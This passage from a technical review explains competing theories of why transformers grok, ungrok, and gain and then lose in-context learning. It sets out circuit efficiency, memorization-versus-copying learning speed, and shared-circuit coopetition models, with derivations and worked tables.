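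To control the speed of learning, Varma and colleagues made each circuit's strength the product of two trainable numbers. The gradient on one number is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows growth. They started one of the generalizing circuit's numbers at 0.005 and the memorizing circuit's corresponding number at 1. Memorization came first, and the generalizing circuit did not grow noticeably until about step 2,500, when it began to replace the memorizing one. The simulation never generalized when they raised $P_G$ to 4, and it generalized without delay when the starting values were equal. They built the generalizing circuit's slower growth into the simulation and leave open why such circuits form more slowly in real networks.

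### The critical dataset size and ungrokking

A circuit that can add numbers doesn't need to change when the training data gains another sum, so its efficiency should not depend on the number of training examples, D. A memorizing circuit has to store the new sum, so it needs a larger parameter norm to reach the same confidence. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient than adding for very small datasets and less efficient for large ones. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$. Changing the amount of weight decay should not move this point, as long as the amount stays above zero, because the relative efficiency of the circuits stays the same.

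They tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs. Random labels forced some networks to memorize, while large training sets produced networks that relied almost entirely on the general algorithm. To reach the same logit, memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the training set size D grew, but generalizing networks did not. The norms varied considerably between random seeds, and the memorizing circuits with the smallest norms were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

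The theory also predicted that a network could grok and then go back to memorizing. If training continues on fewer than $D_{\text{crit}}$ examples, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing, and the network should stop generalizing. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking and observed it when they took networks trained on all 12,769 sums and continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With 800 to 1,000 sums, some networks ended at about 70%. The drop came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. The networks saw no new examples during this continued training, whereas ordinary forgetting usually follows training on new material.

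The experiments also showed that $D_{\text{crit}}$ is not a fixed number. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six clearly settled at a middling test accuracy. One run reached about 70% with roughly 2,000 sums, twice as many as the ungrokking networks needed for the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that $D_{\text{crit}}$ is an oversimplification because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

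A larger problem for the theory is that networks can grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a regularizing effect. Later work treats circuit competition as one explanation among several. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) lists it alongside theories in which the network moves from nearly fixed internal features to learning new ones, or in which reliable grokking requires a minimum amount of data. *ExPLAIND* uses the same addition task to re-examine an earlier proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues, in which regularization removes the memorizing parts after the general circuit has formed. Carroll and colleagues describe grokking as a move to a simpler solution with equal loss, and note that the main form of their loss-complexity tradeoff doesn't cover such moves.

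### Running the theory in reverse

Circuit efficiency can also produce the order seen in transience, where the general strategy comes first. The two circuits enter the simulation's training loss in the same way, so exchanging their norms and starting values gives the same training curve with the circuits' names swapped. The network then generalizes first, and the memorizing circuit begins to replace the generalizing one around step 2,500.

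Circuit efficiency can explain the loss of ICL only if ICL forms sooner than IWL and IWL produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm for the given number of classes, K. Both strategies must also fit the training data equally well, and training must favour small weights. The relevant dataset size is the number of labels to store, K, rather than the number of prompts. An induction head works for any item, so its norm should not grow with K, but the norm needed to store labels should. IWL would then need a smaller norm than ICL below a critical K, and a larger one above it.

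Consider a task with two possible labels. Copying raises the logit of the correct label by a relative to the other label, and recall raises it by b. Let copying have a norm of 2 per unit of logit and recall a norm of √K/10, as it would if each item used its own weights. With λ = 0.01 and κ = 1, the loss is

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(a+b)}\right) + \frac{0.01}{2}\left(4a^2 + \frac{K}{100}\,b^2\right)$$

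For K = 100, recall has a norm of 1. Before recall forms, b = 0 and the loss is lowest at a = 2.29, where the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.91. Once recall is available, the minimum moves to a = 0.71 and b = 2.83. Copying loses more than two thirds of its strength, but the probability of the correct label rises to 0.97 and the total loss falls from 0.201 to 0.079.

| Classes K | Norm of copying | Norm of recall | Copying logit a | Recall logit b | Answer when the two disagree |
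|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.83 | recall |
| 400 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | tie |
| 1,600 | 2 | 4 | 1.97 | 0.49 | copying |

Changing λ does not change the ratio of a to b. With K = 100 and λ = 0.1, the logits shrink to 0.36 and 1.43, but their ratio is still one to four. If recall is the more efficient strategy, stronger weight decay cannot make copying dominant. With λ = 0, every division of the same total logit gives the same loss, so neither strategy has an efficiency advantage.

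Wurgaft and colleagues' results broadly fit this account. At low K their transformers memorized immediately, at moderate K they generalized first and memorized later, and at high K they often continued to generalize. In regression and Markov chains, however, the memorizing predictor also has the lower training loss, so the pattern could be due to training loss rather than weight norm.

In their 2023 paper, Singh and colleagues wrote that if ICL is the more generally useful solution, its transience is "in a sense, the opposite of the grokking phenomenon". They were comparing the order of events, not the efficiency of the circuits, and they concluded that ICL has the lower norm. Varma and colleagues, who cited that work before its publication, similarly hypothesized that, given a large enough dataset, ICL from induction heads "is a generalising algorithm and so is favoured by weight decay".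 Both views conflict with an efficiency explanation of reverse grokking, which requires IWL to be more efficient than ICL.

### What weight decay did to transience

Singh and colleagues repeated their transience experiment with different weight-decay coefficients. Larger coefficients made the decline of ICL gentler, and with coefficients up to 0.0001, ICL could last through the whole training run without declining. In some of these runs, IWL accuracy rose slightly and then fell, as one would expect in ordinary grokking.

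Stronger weight decay preserved ICL, which suggests that copying was more efficient than recall. That would put the 1,600 classes of their standard setup above the critical K. If recall had been more efficient, weight decay should have favoured the switch to recall, and more of it could not have preserved ICL. Weight decay also cannot have caused the original decline, because those runs had none. ICL declined more slowly with more classes, which fits recall becoming less efficient, but it still faded with 12,800 classes, where recall should have been even less efficient.

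Regularization coefficients above 0.0001 made ICL transient again, but IWL accuracy never rose above zero. Singh and colleagues describe these networks as over-regularized. A penalty this strong may leave the weights too small for either strategy, so the result is not good evidence that recall had become more efficient.

The experiment shows which strategy survived, but not how large a weight norm each one used. A more direct test, following Varma and colleagues, would be to train networks on prompts that allow only one strategy and compare their weight norms at equal logits for different values of K. Singh and colleagues did train such networks, but used them to compare accuracy across network widths.

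### Other ways to explain the result

The two strategies may not reach quite the same training loss. Singh and colleagues had suggested that imperfect attention leaves copying with a small error. Suppose that recall lowers the cross-entropy by 0.01 but adds 400 to the sum of squared weights. With a penalty of λ/2 times that sum, recall has the lower total loss only if λ is below 0.00005. ICL would then fade without weight decay and persist with enough of it, as in the experiment. Park and colleagues propose a similar tradeoff for Markov chains, where the strategy that eventually dominates does better on the training data "but perhaps is more complex to represent". In this explanation, circuit efficiency favors copying, and the lower error of recall drives the change.

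Another possibility is that training favours certain solutions even without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues suggested for grokking. To explain transience, this preference would have to be for recall, even though an explicit penalty on the weights favours copying. This is possible because parameter norm is not the only constraint on a network; Varma and colleagues also mention limited space in its internal vectors and interference between circuits. But an explanation based on these constraints would no longer depend on recall having the smaller norm.

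The assumption of two separate circuits may also be wrong. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) found that the strategy that replaced ICL in a two-layer transformer reused much of ICL's circuitry. This strategy recalled the label from the weights but still needed that label to appear somewhere in the context. If the strategies share weights, adding their norms counts the shared weights twice. The standard IWL test can also miss this hybrid strategy because the test leaves the correct label out of the context.

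Weight decay may also affect the two strategies unequally. If copying and recall have separate decay coefficients, the penalty on each is its coefficient multiplied by its squared norm. In the example with K = 1,600, recall would become the strategy with the smaller penalty if copying's coefficient were more than four times recall's. Even a single coefficient can have unequal effects under the Adam optimizer, which Singh and colleagues used, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient separately for each weight. Varma and colleagues used AdamW, which applies weight decay without this rescaling and shrinks all weights by the same proportion.

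Nguyen and Reddy found transience in their one-layer transformer when they regularized attention more heavily than the MLP, and stronger decay on attention made ICL fade sooner. They suggest that the "puzzling observations" of Singh and colleagues may arise because the effects of a global penalty are hard to separate. When Singh and colleagues applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time, ICL still faded with decay only on attention, but decay on the MLPs or the image-processing layers reduced the decline. This fits earlier evidence that MLPs store much of what a transformer memorizes, since decay on them would penalize recall. But ICL also faded in these experiments without any weight decay, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model needs a penalty on attention for ICL to fade at all. Unequal weight decay therefore cannot explain the original decline that Singh and colleagues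 observed.

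## Choosing by learning speed

In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, one circuit grew more slowly only because they gave it a smaller starting value. Nguyen and Reddy instead use the task and the network to derive how fast copying develops. They wanted to explain why a network changes from memorizing to copying as the number of items K grows. In their network, memorizing takes longer as K grows, and above some K the network learns to copy before it has finished memorizing, even though it has not run out of room to memorize.

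### The task and the network

The task is item-label classification with labels of +1 and −1, where every context contains a copy of the query. Each token combines an item with its label, and the query's token has a blank in place of a label. A single attention layer can therefore find the matching item and copy the label from the same token.

The network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP with 512 hidden units per layer. The MLP receives the query's token and the attention layer's output, so it has the information needed for either strategy. Nguyen and Reddy trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, with 128 prompts per step, a learning rate of 0.01 and almost no weight decay (10^−10).

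With N = 100, the network changed from IWL to ICL near K = 10,000. Above this threshold, accuracy on the ICL test stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped to almost 100%.

### Two numbers for copying

To explain this behaviour, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the transformer with a minimal model that rests on two assumptions. One is that the circuits are independent. The MLP looks only at the query and produces a logit $z_{\text{MLP}}$, attention produces another logit $z_{\text{ATT}}$ from the context, and the network adds them. The other is that two numbers, β and w, describe everything important about the attention circuit:

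$$z_{\text{ATT}} = w\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_k\cdot x_q}}$$

Here $x_q$ is the query and $\ell_j$ is the label of item $x_j$. The match strength β controls how much attention favours items that resemble the query, and the readout w controls how much the attended labels affect the answer. Copying requires both β and w to be large. The predicted probability of the label +1 is σ(z), where z is the total logit and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

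Nguyen and Reddy stress that they did not derive this model from the transformer. In the transformer, the output of attention passes through the MLP, so nothing guarantees that the two circuits stay separate. They justify the model by its results. When they trained it the same way as the transformer, it also had a sharp threshold in K and a sudden onset of copying, and copying later faded if they penalized the size of the attention parameters.

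### The loss before copying appears

In high dimensions, the dot product of the query with its copy is close to 1 and its dot product with any other item is close to 0. Suppose the correct label is +1 and the context contains $n_+$ labels of +1. The attention logit is then

$$z_{\text{ATT}} = w\,\frac{(e^{\beta} - 1) + (2n_+ - N)}{e^{\beta} + N - 1}$$

The term $e^\beta - 1$ comes from the extra attention on the matching item. The term $2n_+ - N$ is the surplus of +1 labels in the context. With N = 100, a split of 55 to 45 is typical. Because the query is one of the context items, its label matches the majority label 55% of the time in such a prompt, so even uniform attention gives the network weak evidence about the label.

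Early in training, $z_{\text{ATT}}$ is small, so its effect on the loss can be expanded in powers of $z_{\text{ATT}}$. Let φ be the MLP's logit in favour of the correct label. To first order, a small shift z lowers the loss by σ(−φ)z. The average shift towards the correct label is $we^\beta/N$, made up of $w(e^\beta - 1)/N$ from the match and w/N from the majority hint. To second order, random label surpluses raise the loss by σ(φ)σ(−φ)z²/2, and the average of z² is about w²/N. Adding these terms gives

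$$L \approx L_{\text{MLP}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}w - \frac{c_2 w^2}{2}\right)$$

$$c_1 = \langle\sigma(-\varphi)\rangle, \qquad c_2 = 1 - \frac{\langle\sigma(-\varphi)^2\rangle}{c_1}$$

The angle brackets denote averages over the training items, and $L_{\text{MLP}}$ is the loss the MLP would have by itself. The quantity $c_1$ is the average probability the MLP assigns to the wrong label. Both $c_1$ and $c_2$ start near 1/2, when the MLP is guessing. As it memorizes, $c_1$ falls towards 0 and $c_2$ rises towards 1.

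Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss, so

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

Time t is proportional to the number of training steps, by a factor that the theory does not determine.

Memorization affects these equations only through $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the MLP has learned to give the correct label an average probability of 0.9, $c_1$ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the common factor in both equations is a fifth as large. Memorization leaves less error for copying to reduce, but it doesn't damage the copying circuit or take over its weights. Until the copying circuit appears, copying has almost no effect on memorization, because its contribution to the loss is of order 1/N.

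### How long copying takes to appear

Suppose w starts at 0 and β starts at a small value β₀. At first, $c_2 w$ is small compared with $e^\beta$, so Nguyen and Reddy drop it. Dividing the second equation by the first then gives dβ/dw = w, and therefore

$$w = \sqrt{2(\beta - \beta_0)}$$

Substituting this into the equation for β leaves a single equation:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}\;e^{\beta}$$

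Moving all terms in β to one side and integrating from β₀ to infinity gives

$$\int_{\beta_0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\beta}}{\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}}\,d\beta = e^{-\beta_0}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} = \frac{1}{N}\int_0^{t} c_1\,dt'$$

If the supply of items is unlimited, the MLP cannot memorize them and $c_1$ stays at 1/2. The onset time is then

$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-\beta_0}$$

The derivation assumes that β₀ is close to 0. To show how far the formula holds, the table compares it with a numerical solution of the two original equations for N = 100 and $c_1 = c_2 = 1/2$.

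| Initial match strength β₀ | Onset time from the formula | Onset time from the full equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 95 |
| 0 | 251 | 274 |
| −1 | 681 | about 870 |

Lowering β₀ from 1 to −1 multiplies the onset time by 7.4 according to the formula and by about 9 in the full equations. For strongly negative β₀, Nguyen and Reddy find that the time grows even faster, in proportion to $e^{-2\beta_0}$.

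The same integral explains why copying appears so suddenly. Halfway to the onset time, β has risen by only 0.23. At 95% of that time, it has risen by 2, but a network that started at β₀ = 0 still gives the matching item just 7% of its attention. Larger w makes β grow faster and larger β makes w grow faster, so nearly all the visible change occurs at the end.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in a regression task where only one position in the sequence matters. Its simplified model also reduces to two numbers, a readout and an attention score, and the readout must grow before attention gets a useful training signal. The initial plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the sequence length. But in a two-layer transformer trained with Adam, it grew roughly as the length to the power 0.8. Zucchet and colleagues traced such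 differences to the optimizer, the architecture and details of the task.

The linear dependence on N also assumes that the input joins each item to its label. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a two-layer network that receives items and labels as separate tokens. Its first layer must learn to link each label to its item before the second layer can use that link to find the right label. They proved that the readout forms in a time proportional to N, but the complete induction head takes a time proportional to N². Doubling the context would therefore quadruple the time needed to learn copying.

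### The threshold in K

With a finite number of items, $c_1$ falls during training and copying develops more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy account for this with an effective training time:

$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'$$

This equals ordinary time while the MLP is guessing and slows down as the MLP memorizes. Copying appears when $I_K(t)$ reaches $t_{\text{ICL}}$. If the MLP memorizes everything quickly enough, the effective time levels off at a finite value, $I_K(\infty)$, which they interpret as the time needed to memorize K items. The network learns to copy only if

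$$t_{\text{ICL}} < I_K(\infty)$$

Suppose the MLP's error falls exponentially, so that $c_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t/T}$ and $I_K(\infty) = T$. A network with N = 100 and β₀ = 0 needs 251 units of effective time before copying appears. If T = 1,000, copying appears after 289 units of real time. If T = 300, it appears after 542, and if T = 260, after 865. If T = 250, copying never appears, because once the network has memorized every label, there is no error left for copying to reduce.

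Under this criterion, a larger K could favour copying for two reasons, which Nguyen and Reddy call capacity constraints and differential learning kinetics. In the first case, the MLP never fully memorizes the dataset, so $I_K(t)$ grows without limit and copying must eventually appear. In the second case, the MLP could memorize all K items, but this takes longer than learning to copy. The threshold K\* is then the value of K at which memorizing and learning to copy take equal time.

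To find out which case applied, they trained the MLP on the K labels without attention and measured $c_1$ over time. For K between 500 and 50,000, the error fell fast enough for $I_K(\infty)$ to be finite. The threshold of about 10,000 items at N = 100 is therefore set by the MLP's learning speed, not its capacity. This is plausible because the MLP has at least 300,000 weights, and 10,000 labels amount to only 10,000 bits. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) measured a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter in transformers trained on random binary sequences (*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*).

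The test for a capacity limit can give a positive result when memorization is only very slow. If the error fell as 1/t, it would still go to zero, but $I_K(t)$ would grow without limit. The data distribution can have the same effect. Nguyen and Reddy note that if item frequencies follow a power law with an exponent of at most 1, rare items that the network has not memorized dominate the loss, and copying continues to receive a training signal. This agrees with the earlier finding by Chan, Santoro and colleagues that moderate skew allows ICL to survive alongside IWL.

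The speed account does not rule out capacity limits in other networks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports two thresholds for Markov chains, one set by learning speed and the other by what the network can represent.

### A measured exponent

To predict how the threshold moves, one needs to know how memorization time depends on K. No existing theory supplied this, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it in their MLP experiments and found

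$$I_K(\infty) \sim K^{\nu}, \qquad \nu \approx 0.7$$

Doubling the number of items therefore multiplies the memorization time by about 1.6. Setting the memorization time equal to the onset time gives

$$K^* \sim N^{1/\nu}\,e^{-\beta_0/\nu}$$

up to a constant factor. With ν = 0.7, the exponent 1/ν is 1.43, so doubling the context length raises the threshold by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. If 10,000 items are enough to produce copying at N = 100, about 27,000 would be needed at N = 200. A longer context delays copying, which gives the MLP more time to memorize. The threshold also depends on the starting weights, since lowering β₀ by 1 raises K\* by a factor of about 4.2.

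The exponent of 0.7 is measured, so the theory does not explain its value, and it may differ in other settings. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports that in diffusion and GPT-style generative models, the time at which memorization begins grows almost linearly with training set size, with exponents of about 1.0 to 1.1. With an exponent of exactly 1, doubling N would only double the threshold.

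An exponent below 1 means that the network needs fewer presentations of each item to memorize it when K is larger. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy later observed a similar effect over the course of training. Their transformers usually memorized rare sequences later than common ones, but needed fewer presentations to do so. When the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones, the networks also memorized the new set faster than the first. The rate of memorization grew as a power of training time. However, these transformers learned whole sequences, while the exponent of 0.7 comes from an MLP learning one label per item. Nguyen and colleagues write that a complete theory should still derive the rate exponent from the architecture.

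### Testing the predictions on the transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested six predictions on the original transformer, whose design does not guarantee either assumption of the minimal model. Five of the predictions are about whether and when copying appears.

In the most demanding test, they trained networks at several values of N and K, fitted a smooth step to ICL accuracy at each N, and took the location of the step as the threshold K\*. K\* grew as N^1.41, compared with the predicted N^1.43. They had derived the prediction from MLPs trained without any context, rather than adjusting it to fit the transformer's results. The agreement is closer than the precision of the inputs justifies, since any ν between 0.65 and 0.75 would round to 0.7, and that range gives exponents from 1.54 to 1.33. The theory also predicts only how K\* changes with N, not the value of 10,000 itself.

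To test the onset time, they drew a new set of items at every training step, which made memorization impossible. They recorded when ICL accuracy passed 95%, using at least 100 random seeds at each N. The median time increased linearly with N, as it also did in a two-layer transformer.

If β₀ is normally distributed across seeds, its exponential effect on onset time should produce a long tail of slow seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.5, for instance, the slowest 2.5% of seeds would take at least 2.7 times as long as the median seed. Histograms of onset times from the same runs were long-tailed at every N. This supports the predicted shape but is weaker evidence that variation in β₀ is the cause, because other random features of the starting weights could also produce a long tail.

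Near the threshold, the theory predicts two kinds of outcome, with few in between. In the exponential illustration with T = 260, a network with β₀ = 0.1 learns to copy after 535 units of time, while one with β₀ = −0.1 never does. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near K\* that differed only in their random seeds. At K = 9,666, the networks either learned to copy fairly early or had still not learned after roughly 450,000 steps.

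The test with balanced labels examined the majority hint. Suppose every context contains exactly N/2 labels of each kind. The surplus $2n_+ - N$ is then always zero, and the loss becomes

$$L' \approx L_{\text{MLP}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,(e^{\beta} - 1)$$

In the ordinary task, the hint pushes w upwards even when β is zero, and β then starts to grow. Without the hint, w and β can both stay at zero, and near that point the sign of w + β determines where they go. If w starts at 0.1 and β at −0.2, both end up negative. Attention then avoids the matching item, and the network reverses the labels it reads. This gives a usable signal because the other labels must sum to the opposite of the correct one, but the signal is very weak. With N = 100 and no attention on the match, w would have to reach −99 to produce a logit of 1.

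Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 transformers for each K on balanced contexts with N = 100, and counted a network as having learned to copy if its final ICL accuracy was above 75%. The threshold in K was much higher than with ordinary contexts, and many more networks failed to learn to copy. At K = 31,336, about three times the ordinary threshold, many never learned to copy, and some settled at intermediate accuracy. A theory based only on how much the MLP can store would not predict this, since balancing the labels in the context doesn't change the K labels to be memorized.

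### Why copying fades

After copying appears, almost all attention goes to the matching item, and the total logit for the correct label is φ + w. The loss is then small and approximately exponential. With a penalty of strength λ on w, it is

$$L \approx c_3 e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}, \qquad c_3 = \langle e^{-\varphi}\rangle$$

The new quantity $c_3$ starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes. Memorization continues after copying appears, but the error that drives it is smaller by a factor of about $e^{-w}$, so ICL can last a long time before it fades.

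Without the penalty, w continues to grow, though more and more slowly, and copying never fades. With the penalty, w settles where the two forces on it are equal:

$$c_3 e^{-w} = \lambda w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = W\!\left(\frac{c_3}{\lambda}\right)$$

The Lambert function W solves this kind of equation because W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. W(x) increases with x, so w shrinks as $c_3$ falls. The table uses λ = 0.001, the strength that Nguyen and Reddy applied to w and β to produce transience in the minimal model. Its values are for an MLP that is equally confident about every training item, which is a simplification.

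| $c_3$ | MLP's probability for the correct label | Readout w | Probability of the copied label from attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Copying becomes weak once $c_3$ is about as small as λ. It can fail on new items even at larger values of $c_3$, because the MLP also produces a logit of arbitrary sign for items it has never seen. At $c_3 = 0.01$, the MLP's logits on training items are about 4.6. If its logits on new items are equally large, they outweigh a readout of 1.75, and the network answers about half of the new items incorrectly.

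This mechanism explains why Nguyen and Reddy's transformer lost ICL only when they regularized attention more heavily than the MLP. An equally strong penalty on the MLP would limit its logits and could keep $c_3$ from falling far enough. The attention penalty also had to be moderate, since copying did not fade before training ended if the penalty was too weak and never appeared if it was too strong.

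Nguyen and Reddy's theory can explain which strategy appears first without assuming unequal regularization, but it needs that assumption to explain why in-context learning later fades. This limits what the theory can explain, since Singh and colleagues saw in-context learning fade without any weight decay.

### Copying loss, recall loss and independence

The last of the six predictions links the losses on the two standard tests. While copying dominates, the loss on the ICL test is about $e^{-w}$. On the IWL test, the context contains no match, so attention settles on whichever item happens to be most similar to the query. Its label is correct half the time, which costs almost nothing, and wrong the other half, which costs about w. The average loss is therefore w/2, and eliminating w gives

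$$L_{\text{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\log L_{\text{ICL}}$$

When the ICL loss is 0.01, the IWL loss should be 2.3. This is far worse than the 0.69 from guessing, because a network that copies makes confident predictions that are wrong on half of these prompts. After copying has faded, the MLP likewise makes confident predictions on new items and gets half of them wrong, so $L_{\text{ICL}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\log L_{\text{IWL}}$. In the runs where ICL was transient, the measured losses closely followed these relations.

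Nguyen and Reddy present the relations as consequences of their two assumptions, but the derivation uses only the two extremes, where one strategy outweighs the other and makes confident guesses on prompts it cannot solve. A network whose strategies shared weights could behave the same way at both extremes. The scaling of the threshold is stronger evidence for independence, because it predicts the whole transformer's behaviour from the memorization speed of an isolated MLP. However, that evidence comes from a network with one attention layer, and the 2025 study of strategy coopetition found shared circuitry in a network with two.

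The minimal model also assumes that different items have dot products of exactly zero. With 63 dimensions, the dot products of unrelated items have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the largest of 99 such products is typically near 0.3, compared with 1 for a true match. Longer contexts make close accidental matches more likely. Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail when N becomes large enough for a given dimension, but they do not determine how large.

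## When the two strategies share parts

Nguyen and Reddy's theory gives copying and recall separate circuits. In their 2025 study of strategy coopetition (simultaneous cooperation and competition), Singh and colleagues found that the two can overlap. They trained a two-layer transformer with attention but no MLPs on 12,800 character classes, with two image-label pairs per context. After ICL had faded, the network almost never named a character correctly if its label was missing from the context (0.08% accuracy, where chance is 0.008%). If the correct label was present, even beside the wrong image, the network ranked it above the other label 98.7% of the time. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The weights store which label belongs to the query, and attention finds that label in the context and copies it. ICL also ends by copying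 a label from the context, and both strategies use the same second-layer attention heads for this step. The change from ICL to CIWL happens in the first layer, where each label stops attending to the image before it and attends to itself instead.

### A loss with shared factors

The minimal model reduces the network to four vectors. The vector **p** stands for the first-layer part that only ICL uses, and **r** for the part that only CIWL uses. The vectors **s**₁ and **s**₂ stand for the shared second layer. Stars mark the correct values, which gradient descent has to find by lowering

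$$L = \left(\lVert \mathbf p^*\otimes\mathbf s_1^*\otimes\mathbf s_2^* - \mathbf p\otimes\mathbf s_1\otimes\mathbf s_2\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\,\lVert \mathbf r^*\otimes\mathbf s_1^*\otimes\mathbf s_2^* - \mathbf r\otimes\mathbf s_1\otimes\mathbf s_2\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert\mathbf p\otimes\mathbf r\rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the array of all products of the vectors' entries, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. The two strategies' errors are multiplied together because either strategy alone can solve the task. The constant μ is a small error that ICL can never remove, which gives CIWL the advantage in the long run. The last term, of strength γ, penalizes having both **p** and **r**, since the first layer can't fully support both strategies.

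Singh and colleagues used μ = γ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1. They gave **r** 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, and divided each vector's squared norm by its number of entries, which makes longer vectors slower to learn. The slower growth of CIWL is therefore an assumption, as it was for the generalizing circuit in Varma and colleagues' simulation.

To see how the terms interact, suppose that every vector already points in the right direction and only its size has to change. Let p and r be the sizes of **p** and **r** relative to their correct values, and let both shared vectors have relative size s. The strength of copying is then ps², the strength of recall is rs², and the loss becomes

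$$L = \left[(1-ps^2)^2+\mu\right](1-rs^2)^2 + \gamma p^2r^2$$

One step of gradient descent changes the sizes by

$$\Delta p = \tfrac{1}{10}\left[s^2(1-ps^2)(1-rs^2)^2 - \gamma p r^2\right]$$

$$\Delta r = \tfrac{1}{80}\left[s^2(1-rs^2)\left((1-ps^2)^2+\mu\right) - \gamma p^2 r\right]$$

$$\Delta s = \tfrac{s}{10}\left[p(1-ps^2)(1-rs^2)^2 + r(1-rs^2)\left((1-ps^2)^2+\mu\right)\right]$$

The factors 1/10 and 1/80 come from the vector lengths of 20 and 160. The strategies cooperate through Δs, because both increase the shared part until one of them is complete. They compete through the γ terms and the product of the errors, since each strategy's progress shrinks the other's learning signal.

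### One run of the model

The table follows these equations from p = r = s = 0.2.

| Step | Shared part s² | Copying ps² | Recall rs² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 60 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 1.66 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 2.17 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 730 | 2.29 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,600 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

At the start, recall contributes slightly more than half of the gradient on s. Copying benefits sooner from the growth of s because p learns faster than r, and copying passes half strength around step 32. If the loss contained only the copying error, copying would not reach half strength until about step 41.

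Once copying is complete, the factor that multiplies recall's error has dropped from about 1.1 to 0.1. Recall keeps improving, but about eleven times more slowly than it would at the same error with the original factor. As rs² approaches 1, the term that sustains p vanishes, leaving only the penalty −γpr². From then on, p shrinks by about 0.2% per step. Both constants are necessary for this decline. With γ = 0, nothing would remove copying after the network had learned it.

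The published simulations start from random vectors, which mostly point in the wrong directions, so their timing differs. Singh and colleagues ran 12 random seeds and usually saw the same rise and fall of ICL, although some seeds never left the initial plateau. Their simulation also produced a dip they had not built in: CIWL briefly got worse when ICL was nearly complete, at about 5,000 steps. They then found a similar dip in the loss curve of the real transformer. They suspect the competition term, but the shared vectors could also be responsible, because larger shared vectors magnify the error in **r** while it still points mostly in the wrong direction. The run in the table has no such dip, which fits this second explanation, since its **r** points the right way from the start.

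### A prediction about lasting ICL

Suppose copying is complete (ps² = 1) and r is close to zero. The push on r is then proportional to s²μ. If μ is positive, r grows and eventually displaces p. If μ = 0, the push vanishes and the penalty −γp²r shrinks any remaining r. In this model, ICL should therefore last if it forms faster than CIWL and is equally accurate in the long run. In simulations with μ = 0, the strategy that formed faster became dominant and stayed dominant.

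To test this in a transformer, Singh and colleagues had to find out what puts ICL at a disadvantage. In their ordinary data, the matching image in the context is usually a different drawing of the query's character, so ICL has to match two varying images, while CIWL matches the query to a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues removed this difference by making the matching image an exact copy of the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so storing the labels was as hard as before.

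With exact copies, ICL appeared and persisted, and the network's accuracy approached 100% on the stricter ICL test with swapped labels. Exact copies also worked in the 12-layer design of the 2023 transience experiments, with eight pairs per context. ICL showed no sign of decline in that run, but the evidence is less complete because ICL had only partly faded in the comparison run when training ended.

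This result may explain some of the disagreement between earlier experiments. Nguyen and Reddy's contexts always contain an exact copy of the query, and their networks lost ICL only under a penalty on attention. Chan, Chen and colleagues also saw ICL persist on synthetic data without noise, where the context item and the query were identical. The persistence of ICL doesn't show that μ is exactly zero in these experiments, since a very small disadvantage would take a long time to have an effect.

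### What independent circuits would predict

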